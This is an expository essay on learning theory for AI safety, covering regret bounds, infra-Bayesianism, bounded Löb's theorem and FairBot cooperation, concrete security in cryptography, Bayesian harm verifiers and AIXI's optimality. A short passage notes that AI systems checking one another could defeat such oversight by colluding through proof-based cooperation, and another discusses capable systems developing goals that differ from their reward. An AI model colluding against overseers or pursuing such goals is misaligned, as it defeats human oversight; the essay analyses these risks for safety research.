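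The definition still includes some learners that are too slow to use. The bound guarantees an average regret below ε once T exceeds (p(n)/ε)^(1/α). With p(n) = n³, α = ½ and n = 100, it guarantees an average loss of one cent only after 10¹⁶ turns, or about 300 years at a million turns a second. If α is 0.01, the guarantee of an average loss of ten cents applies only after 10¹⁰⁰ turns, even when p(n) is 1. The definition rules out delays that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but whether a polynomial delay is tolerable depends on numbers it doesn't specify.

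### Limited computation and incomplete models

The agenda starts from AIXI and lists what would have to change before anything like it could run. AIXI's calculation covers every environment that a program could simulate, and no computer can carry it out. Restricting AIXI to programs that finish within a time limit gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, though usually far too slowly.

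Kosoy distinguishes two degrees of feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses. Descriptions 100 bits long can specify 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, so such an algorithm may still be too slow to use. Strong feasibility requires a running time that stays polynomial for the full hypothesis space. Theorists can guarantee this only in narrow cases, such as environments with few states. The real world isn't one of these cases, since even thirty objects that can each be in ten conditions have 10³⁰ joint states. An efficient learner would have to exploit structure in its environment, such as the separation between processes at different scales.

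Kosoy recommends first proving regret bounds without any limit on computing, then aiming for weak feasibility, and leaving strong feasibility until last. This is close to the approach of people who begin with limit theorems, except that she expects a rate even at the first stage. Some rates are impossible regardless of computing power, because the environment may contain traps or require the agent to guess a password.

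The other main obstacle is that the true environment may lie outside the hypothesis class. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, along with other agents that may be just as complex. Kosoy and Pathak give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game repeatedly, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes him, and her regret bound no longer applies. An AI system and its users are in a similar position when each is learning about the other.

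Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy on a fixed list. For bandits, as Kosoy and Pathak note, the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies on the list, so a list of a trillion strategies multiplies the regret by a million. In more general reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, an agnostic learner usually needs an impossible amount of data.

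### A policy that fails on a simple pattern

Low regret across a broad class does not guarantee sensible behavior just outside it. The pattern-following agent described earlier, from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, is an example. On each turn it chooses action X, which incurs no loss, or action Y, which incurs a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. It knows these losses, so it should always choose X. Instead, it starts with Y, keeps choosing Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks.

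Let the hypothesis class be all bandits. While the agent keeps choosing Y, any bandit produces independent observations with fixed probabilities, like coin tosses. If the coin is fair, the pattern continues each turn with probability ½, so the expected number of wrong actions is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. For the worst bandit, which produces a 0 about 73% of the time, the expected number is still only 2.15. The policy's regret is therefore below 2.2 in every bandit, however long it runs. This explicit bound is far better than any bound proportional to √T.

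No bandit reliably alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In an environment that does, the same policy loses a million in a million turns. The pattern doesn't have to be perfect. A similar policy that tolerates up to √n repeated observations in the first n, or 100 in 10,000, also has low regret in every bandit.

An agent with more hypotheses can still fail, but on different sequences. A machine with two states can produce the alternating sequence, so an agent that learns all suitable finite-state environments can't fail on it. But that agent can fail on the sequence that has a 1 at each square-free position (one, like 6 or 10, that is not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No finite-state machine can produce this sequence, even though its rule is also simple.

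The exposition concedes that the policy looks contrived, and asks why anyone would end up with an agent that has this particular flaw. This is a fair reason to doubt that real systems fail in this way, but it doesn't fix the theorem, which was meant to provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on such doubts.

Choosing the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret removes some of these flaws, but not all. In another of the exposition's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises a long run of good observations if the agent takes the worse action until a certain turn. The agent obeys, no reward comes, and a new message makes a new promise. Suppose the agent's prior gives a fair amount of probability to worlds where such promises are true and very little to any other world where such messages appear. Then the best policy under that prior is to keep obeying for a substantial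 part of the agent's life.

A more natural prior might prevent this. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that if every second bit of a sequence is the same, a version of Solomonoff's predictor eventually becomes nearly certain of those bits, however irregular the bits between them are. This result is encouraging, but it is a limit theorem about a predictor that takes no actions.

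### Infra-Bayesianism

People seem to manage without a complete model of the world. Someone can learn that a hot stove burns without having an opinion about tomorrow's weather. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to give artificial agents a similar ability. Its hypotheses, called laws, describe only part of the environment. For example, a law might specify only that the chance of seeing a 1 after a certain action is between 30% and 50%.

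An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its worst case. An imaginary adversary called Murphy knows the policy and picks whatever does the most damage within the law. The regret of a policy π under a law Λ is

(worst expected loss of π under Λ) − (smallest worst expected loss that any policy achieves under Λ)

Learning works much as before. The agent starts with a class of laws and must have low regret under each of them. The pessimism applies only to what the laws leave unspecified, so an agent that learns a law limiting some danger can rely on that limit when it plans.

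The alternating sequence shows how far this helps. Suppose the agent still loses 1 whenever it chooses Y, and now loses 3 whenever it observes a 1. Under a law that leaves Murphy completely free, alternating makes the agent lose an average of 2.5 a turn, with 1.5 from the observations and 1 from choosing Y. Murphy can increase the loss to 3 a turn by producing a 1 every time. The flaw therefore does not worsen the worst case in the long run, and the flawed policy still has low regret. If the law restricts Murphy enough to prevent steady alternation, the pattern soon breaks, as it does in a bandit.

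The result is better for the square-free sequence. The class might contain a law that requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest to Murphy, who could then produce a 1 at two thirds of positions. About 61% of positions are square-free, so imitating the square-free sequence would mean producing a 0 instead of a 1 on only about 6% of turns. Murphy would sacrifice an average of 0.18 a turn to make a policy that fails on the sequence lose an extra 1 every turn. The failure therefore increases the policy's worst-case loss, so the policy can't have low regret under this law. The law describes the sequence closely enough to rule out the failure, though not exactly. Infra-Bayesians hope that a manageable set of laws could do the same for every environment an agent is likely to meet.

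The guarantee no longer holds when things go unexpectedly well. For example, an agent that has learned that the stove burns might see the rain stop and find a coin in its pocket. If these gains are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, and no law in its class accounts for them, it could touch the stove and still lose less than its worst case allows. Kosoy replies that a natural algorithm would follow the best plan for some plausible hypothesis, and would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This may well be true of natural algorithms, but the regret bound alone doesn't imply it.

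According to the exposition, the general guarantees theorists can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) has since extended a very general theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting, with slightly looser bounds than the originals. Its theorems give rates but don't address running time. Kosoy and Pathak have an efficient learner for one special case.

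### Does deep reinforcement learning already have a rate?

Kosoy thinks the theory applies to the neural networks in the systems companies build, even though nobody derived those networks from a regret bound. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. On this view, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, already satisfies such a bound, but theorists have yet to identify the prior and the rate. As a first step, she cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks trained on fixed data can learn anything a similar network with smooth enough components can express.

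The claim depends heavily on the word "natural". *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* proves that, for any method of predicting a sequence, some Bayesian predictor matches its performance over n observations up to an added term of O(log n), with small hidden constants. So in passive prediction, the existence of a suitable prior reveals almost nothing about a method. A useful theorem about deep learning would have to describe the prior well enough for people to judge which environments it gives substantial weight. That description is still missing, and AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists how training and built-in biases shape generalisation as something still to be understood.

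Bayesian regret measures how well an agent performs, and an agent can perform well without doing any Bayesian reasoning. This weakens another objection from some alignment researchers, that many deep learning systems don't look Bayesian because they keep no list of hypotheses and update no probabilities.

A more serious doubt is whether low regret bounds can be proved for very capable systems. A system that invents new concepts and works out their consequences may have to direct its own learning by choosing what to think about. Such a system could develop goals that differ from its reward, and it would then have high regret whenever it acted on them. No one could then prove a low regret bound for the whole class of such systems without further assumptions that exclude the misaligned ones, and finding those assumptions is a large part of the alignment problem.

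## The case for explicit numbers: program cooperation and cryptography

People who favour explicit numbers hold that a theorem meant to guide engineering is unfinished until it gives them. For example, an engineer choosing the length of an encryption key has to know whether that length is "sufficiently large".

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, takes this view of two theorems about AI in *Math for AI Safety*, which invites other mathematicians into the field. Its first open problem is about proof length, and its second is about how many experiments a certain inference needs. They are labeled MAIS-01 and MAIS-02 in a public collection of problems called MAIS, short for Math for AI Safety.

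### Programs that read each other's code

MAIS-01 comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so players who can't see each other's plans should both defect, even though each would get twice as many points if both cooperated.

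The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A player could use a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players used it, the programs would cooperate, and neither player would gain by switching to a program that defects. But the arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code makes the two programs different, and both then defect.

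A program called FairBot instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the two cooperate. This outcome is harder to see because each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, which seems circular. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this case, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

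### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Numbers can encode proofs, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence stating that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "□φ → φ" (if φ is provable, then φ), it also proves φ.

If arithmetic is consistent, the condition fails for some sentences, even though we expect provable sentences to be true. One example is when φ is "0 = 1". The sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

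Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves φ, and both searches succeed.

A short proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". A standard technique produces such a sentence for any φ.

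1. Suppose ψ has a proof. By checking that proof, arithmetic can also prove □ψ. Since ψ amounts to □ψ → φ, the two proofs combine into a proof of φ. Arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, arithmetic proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. The sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so arithmetic has now proved ψ.
4. Checking the proof of ψ gives □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

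Each step makes the final proof longer, which doesn't matter to a program that can search forever.

### A limit on the search

Critch studied a version of FairBot that could run on a real computer. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two copies defect against each other if k is too small for such a proof. Critch's theorem, a bounded form of Löb's, implies that they cooperate once k exceeds some threshold, but doesn't give the threshold.

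The bounded proof follows the same four steps while keeping track of lengths. Adapting a general argument to a particular k takes O(log k) characters, mostly to write the number k. The self-referring sentence is now about proofs up to an intermediate length g(k), and a second length, h(k), is allowed for checking them. The argument requires the O(log k) characters to fit within g(k), the check to fit within h(k), and everything together to fit within k. Critch chooses g and h so that all three hold once k is large enough, but does not calculate the constants.

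Let E(ℓ) be the number of characters the system needs to prove, from within, that a given sentence has a proof of length ℓ. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(ℓ) to be proportional to ℓ in practical systems. If C is the constant hidden in O(log k), the three comparisons can all hold only if E(C × log₂k) is less than k. Suppose C is 1,000. The theorem is true in both of the following cases, but they require very different values of k. If E(ℓ) is 10ℓ, k must be at least about 174,000 characters, the length of a short book. If E(ℓ) is ℓ¹⁶, k must be at least about 10⁸⁷, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

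Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate if both are fair in a technical sense. The order of the quantifiers causes the same difficulty as it did for the coin. Every pair of fair programs has a threshold, but the threshold may depend on the pair, so a designer who doesn't know the opponent can't use the theorem to set k.

### A budget for proofs

MAIS-01 asks for the missing number in a general form, namely how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. Levine would like a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard proof system, and then an explicit threshold for two FairBots. A more modest start would be to tabulate the smallest k at which two particular programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

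While checking the problem, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and suggested a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. The gap seems to have involved the word "eventually". The corrected argument needs what Levine calls "internal domination", which apparently means that one length must eventually exceed another and the proof system must be able to prove this.

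*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved bounded Löb for one specific system, Peano arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. Lean has checked the proof, which is part of about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by Claude models. Earlier work had assumed that the internal check grows linearly, but the paper proves a polynomial bound of degree 16. This is enough for a limit theorem, because any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k. The calculation with ℓ¹⁶ shows why the result may be far from a usable budget. The paper proves that the threshold exists but does not compute it.

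An explicit lower limit on k is easy to find, because a proof in this proof system is at least as long as the sentence it proves. Two FairBots therefore defect if k is smaller than the length of the sentence "FairBot cooperates". This may interest people who want to prevent cooperation, since some safety methods have AI systems check one another, and the systems could defeat these methods by colluding. An overseer would want to know the largest k at which this kind of collusion is still impossible, but so far this lower limit is the only figure available.

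Some results need no threshold. CupodBot reverses the rule of the bounded FairBot, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. What happens when the two meet was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns a proof that CupodBot cooperates into a proof that FairBot defects, and vice versa, so the two bots' searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both must therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every value of k.

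In other pairings, nobody knows the outcome even for very large k. Suppose FairBot's opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot this search fails, so the opponent cooperates. But to verify this, FairBot must find a proof of at most k symbols that another search with the same limit k fails. From such a proof one could derive, within the same proof system and in about k symbols, that the system has no contradiction of length about k. Logicians have proved that this takes at least k^ε symbols for some positive ε, but they don't know whether about k symbols are enough. Raising k doesn't help, because it also enlarges the search that has to fail. Even a limit theorem about these two programs would need a fairly precise estimate of proof length.

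A budget for proof length would still not be a budget for computing time, because trying every string of 174,000 characters is infeasible. Running the programs would also be impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues work out the results of their games by proving theorems about them. A real agent would need an efficient prover, or an opponent that supplied the proof along with its code.

### How many experiments reveal a world model?

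MAIS-02 starts from a theorem that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024. The theorem concerns agents that keep choosing well when an experimenter changes how their environment works. By watching such an agent's choices, the experimenter can reconstruct a causal model of the environment, including which variables affect which others and how strongly.

Suppose a patient has one of two hidden conditions. Treatment A cures 80% of patients with the first condition and none with the second, while treatment B cures 40% of patients with the second and none with the first. An experimenter sets the probability α of the first condition, tells the agent α, and records which treatment the agent chooses. Treatment A cures a fraction 0.8α of patients and treatment B cures 0.4(1 − α), so an ideal agent switches from B to A when α passes one third. An experimenter who knows only A's 80% cure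 rate can calculate B's 40% from the switch point.

The theorem also covers agents that are slightly less than ideal. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.03, it can choose either treatment whenever the treatments' cure rates differ by at most three percentage points. The switch might then come anywhere between 0.308 and 0.358, and the experimenter's estimate for B could be anything from 36% to 45%. In general, the theorem bounds the error by a function that is zero when regret is zero and grows linearly for small regret.

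So far we have assumed that the experimenter knows exactly how the agent would respond to every α. In practice, an experimenter sees one action at a time, and the agent may choose partly at random. At α = 0.417, treatment A is ten points better, and an agent could choose B 30% of the time without exceeding a regret of 0.03. By Hoeffding's inequality, 58 trials are enough to be 99% sure that the more frequent choice is the better treatment. At α = 0.384, the difference is 6.1 points, the agent could choose B 49% of the time, and the experimenter would need about 34,000 trials for the same confidence. When the difference is below six points, the agent could choose the worse treatment more often than the better one, and no number of trials would reveal that it was the worse one.

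MAIS-02 asks for a theorem that extends this calculation to any finite diagram of binary variables with a known utility. The theorem should give the number of experiments that is enough to determine the causal graph and its probabilities to within a chosen error, and show how that number depends on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams.

### Cryptography's change of standard

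Cryptographers went through a similar change in the 1990s. They can rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure, so they prove a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. If factoring is as hard as it seems, no such attack exists.

Early reductions were asymptotic. A scheme counted as secure if every attacker whose running time was polynomial in the key length n had a "negligible" chance of success, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows. A scheme could meet this definition even if anyone could break it in a second at every key length up to a million bits.

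Even when the hard problem is hard at the chosen length, the reduction may be too inefficient to give a useful guarantee. Suppose it turns an attack that takes t steps into a factoring method that takes n⁵ × t steps. For a 2,048-bit key, n⁵ is 2⁵⁵. If factoring takes 2¹¹² steps, a common estimate at this length, the reduction rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁵⁷ steps, which is about a day's work for a thousand ordinary processor cores.

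Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and several colleagues replaced this standard with concrete security. Their theorems state how long an attacker may run and how likely it is to succeed, and give an explicit formula relating these figures to the difficulty of the underlying problem. A reduction is tight if it shows that breaking the scheme is almost as hard as solving that problem, and loose if it leaves open that breaking the scheme is much easier.

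Bellare and Rogaway's 1996 paper on digital signatures shows why the difference matters. In an RSA scheme called full-domain hash, the signer converts a message into a number with a public hash function and then applies the secret key. Their reduction for this scheme bounds the chance of a forgery by the chance of breaking RSA multiplied by roughly the number of hashes the attacker can compute. If an attacker can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes and has at most a 2⁻⁶¹ chance of breaking RSA in the available time, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a forgery is at most about one half. Bellare and Rogaway then designed PSS, which adds randomness to each signature and has an almost tight reduction. PSS is now part of the RSA standards.

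### A proof that allows negative time

In a series of papers beginning in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that cryptographers often cited loose reductions as if they were tight. One of their examples is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces bits meant to look random. It starts with a secret number and repeatedly squares it, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by N, a product of two large secret primes. After each squaring, it outputs the last j bits of that remainder.

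Anyone who could tell a long output of the generator from truly random bits could also factor N. The asymptotic theorem allows j, the number of bits used per squaring, to grow in proportion to log₂n, where n is the number of bits in N. In 1994 Donald Eastlake, Stephen Crocker and Jeffrey Schiller drew on this result to recommend that internet software use at most about log₂n bits per squaring. They wrote that predicting further bits would then be provably as hard as factoring. For a 768-bit N, this rule allows nine bits.

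In 2005 Andrey Sidorenko and Berry Schoenmakers published a version of the theorem with explicit constants. Suppose the generator outputs M bits in all, ε is the advantage that an attacker must not reach, and factoring N takes L(n) steps. Let δ be ε/((2ʲ − 1) × M). The theorem guarantees security against attackers that run for at most

L(n) × δ² / (36 × n × log₂n) − 2^(2j+9) × n / δ⁴

steps. Koblitz and Menezes put in nine bits per squaring, ten million bits of output and an advantage of 1%. These values make δ about 2 × 10⁻¹². Factoring a 768-bit number takes something like 3 × 10²⁰ steps, so the first term is far below a single step, while the second is about 2¹⁹². The guarantee therefore covers attackers that run for at most −2¹⁹² steps. There are none.

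This doesn't show that the generator is insecure, and its best-known weakness is still that someone might factor N. But the proof gives no assurance at this size. By the usual estimates of factoring time, N would need roughly 21,000 bits for the limit to be positive at nine bits per squaring. Squaring numbers that long by the ordinary method takes more than 700 times as long as squaring numbers of the current size.

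### What a loose proof is worth

A loose reduction can still rule out whole classes of attack. Some older generators multiply by a constant and add another at each step, and an attacker can predict them after a few outputs, however large the numbers are. A similar attack on Blum-Blum-Shub would give a fast factoring method for large enough N, even through a very loose reduction. The proof is therefore good evidence that the design has no such flaw, although an engineer can't use it to choose the size of N.

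The loss may also come from the proof rather than the scheme. In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better reduction for full-domain hash, whose loss depends on the number of signatures the attacker sees instead of the number of hashes it computes. With 2³⁰ signatures, this cuts the loss from a factor of 2⁶⁰ to about 2³⁰ without changing the scheme.

Insisting on tight proofs may lead to worse designs. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang showed in 2003 that adding one random bit to each message before hashing makes the reduction for full-domain hash nearly tight. The signer must use the same bit whenever it signs the same message again, which takes extra memory or another secret. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that one bit could make signatures much safer in practice. If they are right, the change complicates the scheme mainly to improve the theorem.

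The same caution applies to FairBot. If someone proved an explicit threshold of 10⁸⁷, two FairBots might still cooperate at smaller limits, but the proof wouldn't establish whether they do. An explicit bound is most useful when it is good enough to justify a design choice. Otherwise, it is mainly a reason to look for a better proof or other evidence.

Cryptographers' formulas need an estimate of how hard factoring is, and they have one from decades of attempts to factor large numbers. Few quantities in alignment have been measured as thoroughly.

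### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extend the demand for explicit numbers to AI systems in general. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the system's actions against both. Any upper bound the verifier gives on the probability of failure depends on the world model, much as a cryptographic bound depends on the difficulty of factoring, so the bound may be wrong if the model is wrong.

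Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work with similar aims. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a future in which cyber-physical control systems, among others, have quantitative guarantees. One part of the programme funds long-term bets on theory and infrastructure, and the other pays teams to apply existing methods to real problems.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that considers many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. To judge an action, the verifier multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. This makes it cautious without blocking an action whenever some far-fetched theory predicts harm.

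If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, and the true theory is among those considered, then the estimate eventually stays at or above the true chance of harm. This is a limit theorem. Bengio and colleagues don't prove a rate for it, but they point out how to get one under further assumptions, because the odds in favour of the true theory over any rival grow, on average, by a fixed factor per observation.

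The number of observations the verifier needs depends heavily on the factor by which each one multiplies the true theory's odds. Suppose the true theory gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, and its only rival gives 10%. The verifier's estimate switches from 10% to 50% once the true theory's probability exceeds one sixth. If that probability starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and each observation typically multiplies the odds by 1.01, the switch takes around 6,800 observations. If the factor is 1.000001, it takes around 68 million, and until then the verifier reports 10%, a fifth of the true risk.

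Bengio and colleagues also obtain bounds for data that aren't independent, and these hold with a chosen probability. One explicit bound follows from a standard fact about Bayesian updating: with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. The true chance of harm is then at most the verifier's largest product divided by δ and by that starting value.

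This bound holds from the first observation and has no hidden constants, but it requires assuming a minimum for the true theory's starting probability. If the minimum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 1%, certifying that an action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm requires every product to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁵. A theory that predicts certain harm and starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would therefore block the action until the data made the theory ten thousand times less likely.

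## Optimality in the limit when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that can undo its mistakes may make many of them and still do well in the long run. If a single mistake can be permanent, a theorem about the long run may only describe what the agent does after it has lost everything of value. Theorists disagree about whether eventual optimality is still worth proving in that case. Much of the disagreement grew out of attempts to define the sense in which AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-seeking agent, is optimal.

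### AIXI and its optimality claims

On each turn AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a program could simulate. Each environment ν has a prior weight w(ν) of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so simple worlds count for more. Averaging the environments with these weights gives a mixture

ξ = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν

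and AIXI follows a policy with the highest expected reward in ξ. Later rewards count for less. For example, a dollar on one turn might be worth as much as 99 cents on the turn before. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the maximum reward forever, which theorists call heaven, and a value of 0 means no reward ever again, or hell.

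AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, because no policy has a higher average value under AIXI's own prior. This guarantee is only as good as the prior, which depends on the universal machine used to measure complexity. In prediction, the choice of machine matters little because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal machine whose prior makes the policy as close to Bayes-optimal as we like.

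Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this standard can't single out AIXI, though it looks more objective because it doesn't depend on a prior. For policy B to beat policy A in this sense, the two must act differently after some history. But some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts like A, and nothing to any other. A does better than B there, so B doesn't beat A in this sense.

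### Why AIXI can stop exploring

A third standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's value to approach the best achievable value. Leike and Hutter construct a case in which AIXI fails this standard. Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as always pulling the same lever. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell as soon as it does anything else. AIXI's prior then mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

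While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), and any departure from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If AIXI expects more than ε from following π, it follows π and never collects the evidence that would lead it to depart from π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.01, AIXI could earn two cents a turn from its lever forever and never try the neighbouring lever, which might pay a dollar. The universal machine behind this prior isn't very unusual by one common measure, because it can run any program for the ordinary machine with about seven extra bits.

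An agent with a more reasonable prior can also stop too early. Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments will, in some of them, end up permanently half a unit of value below the optimum. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example of how this happens. One action always pays 50 cents. Another pays nothing until some unknown turn and a dollar a turn from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never pays. Trying the second action early is worthwhile because the agent's prior gives a one-in-four chance that it pays from the start. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. That is too small to justify giving up another 50 cents, so the agent never tries again. If the payments begin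 on turn 101, the agent earns 50 cents a turn forever when it could have earned a dollar.

It's hard to call stopping irrational, since further tries would be a waste in 102 cases out of 103. Asymptotic optimality still requires the agent to keep trying, and the losses become much more serious when a failed try costs more than 50 cents.

### What agents can achieve in the limit

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of asymptotic optimality. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value converges to the best value available from its current position, in every environment of the class. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap between these two values only has to shrink to zero on average over time, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if the share of turns they take up shrinks to zero.

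No deterministic policy achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, under any computable discount function. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. An agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on, a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same history in both environments. In the second, its value stays at ½ or less when it could have had at least ¾.

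Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can run the agent's program, predict its next action and reward only the alternatives. Weakly optimal policies do exist for the usual kind of discounting, although they aren't computable. One acts as if the true environment were the first in a list that fits its experience so far. On turn n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log n turns.

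Discounting matters because it sets the agent's effective horizon, the number of turns that contain nearly all of the discounted future's weight. If each turn counts 1% less than the one before, 99% of the weight falls within the next 459 turns. To find out whether a long course of action yields more reward, an agent has to explore for a whole horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each exploration takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and the average gap between the agent's value and the optimal value can't shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter give a discount function of this kind for which no weakly optimal deterministic policy exists, computable or not.

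Agents that sometimes act at random can do better. An agent that explores on turn t with probability 1/t explores more and more rarely but never stops. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a randomly exploring agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, as long as its horizon stays bounded.

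Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simpler method. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy earns. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best available value tends to zero under any discounting. They say that the rate of convergence is unknown and that concrete rates for such a large class are "likely impossible".

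Like the logical induction criterion, these theorems put no bound on how long a builder must wait for good performance. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that any finite number of turns is irrelevant to them, so the agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" in the meantime. Computing each action also involves a limit. Leike describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody watching the guesses can tell whether they have settled. AIXI is not limit computable in general, because a program may never settle whether two actions are exactly tied, but policies that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's value are.

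### Regret and recovery

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. Regret compares it with the best it could have done from the start. The difference is greatest in the two worlds, mentioned earlier, where one opening action leads to heaven in the first world and to hell in the second, and any other does the reverse. An agent that chooses this action with probability p has an expected regret over T turns of

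(1 − p) × T in the first world, and p × T in the second

so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. Very short programs can simulate both worlds, so a class that includes all computable environments includes both. No sublinear regret bound can cover that class, however much computing power the agent has.

Yet every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, because nothing the agent does after the first turn makes any difference. Even an agent that enters hell on its first turn counts as optimal from its second turn onward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and think it unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

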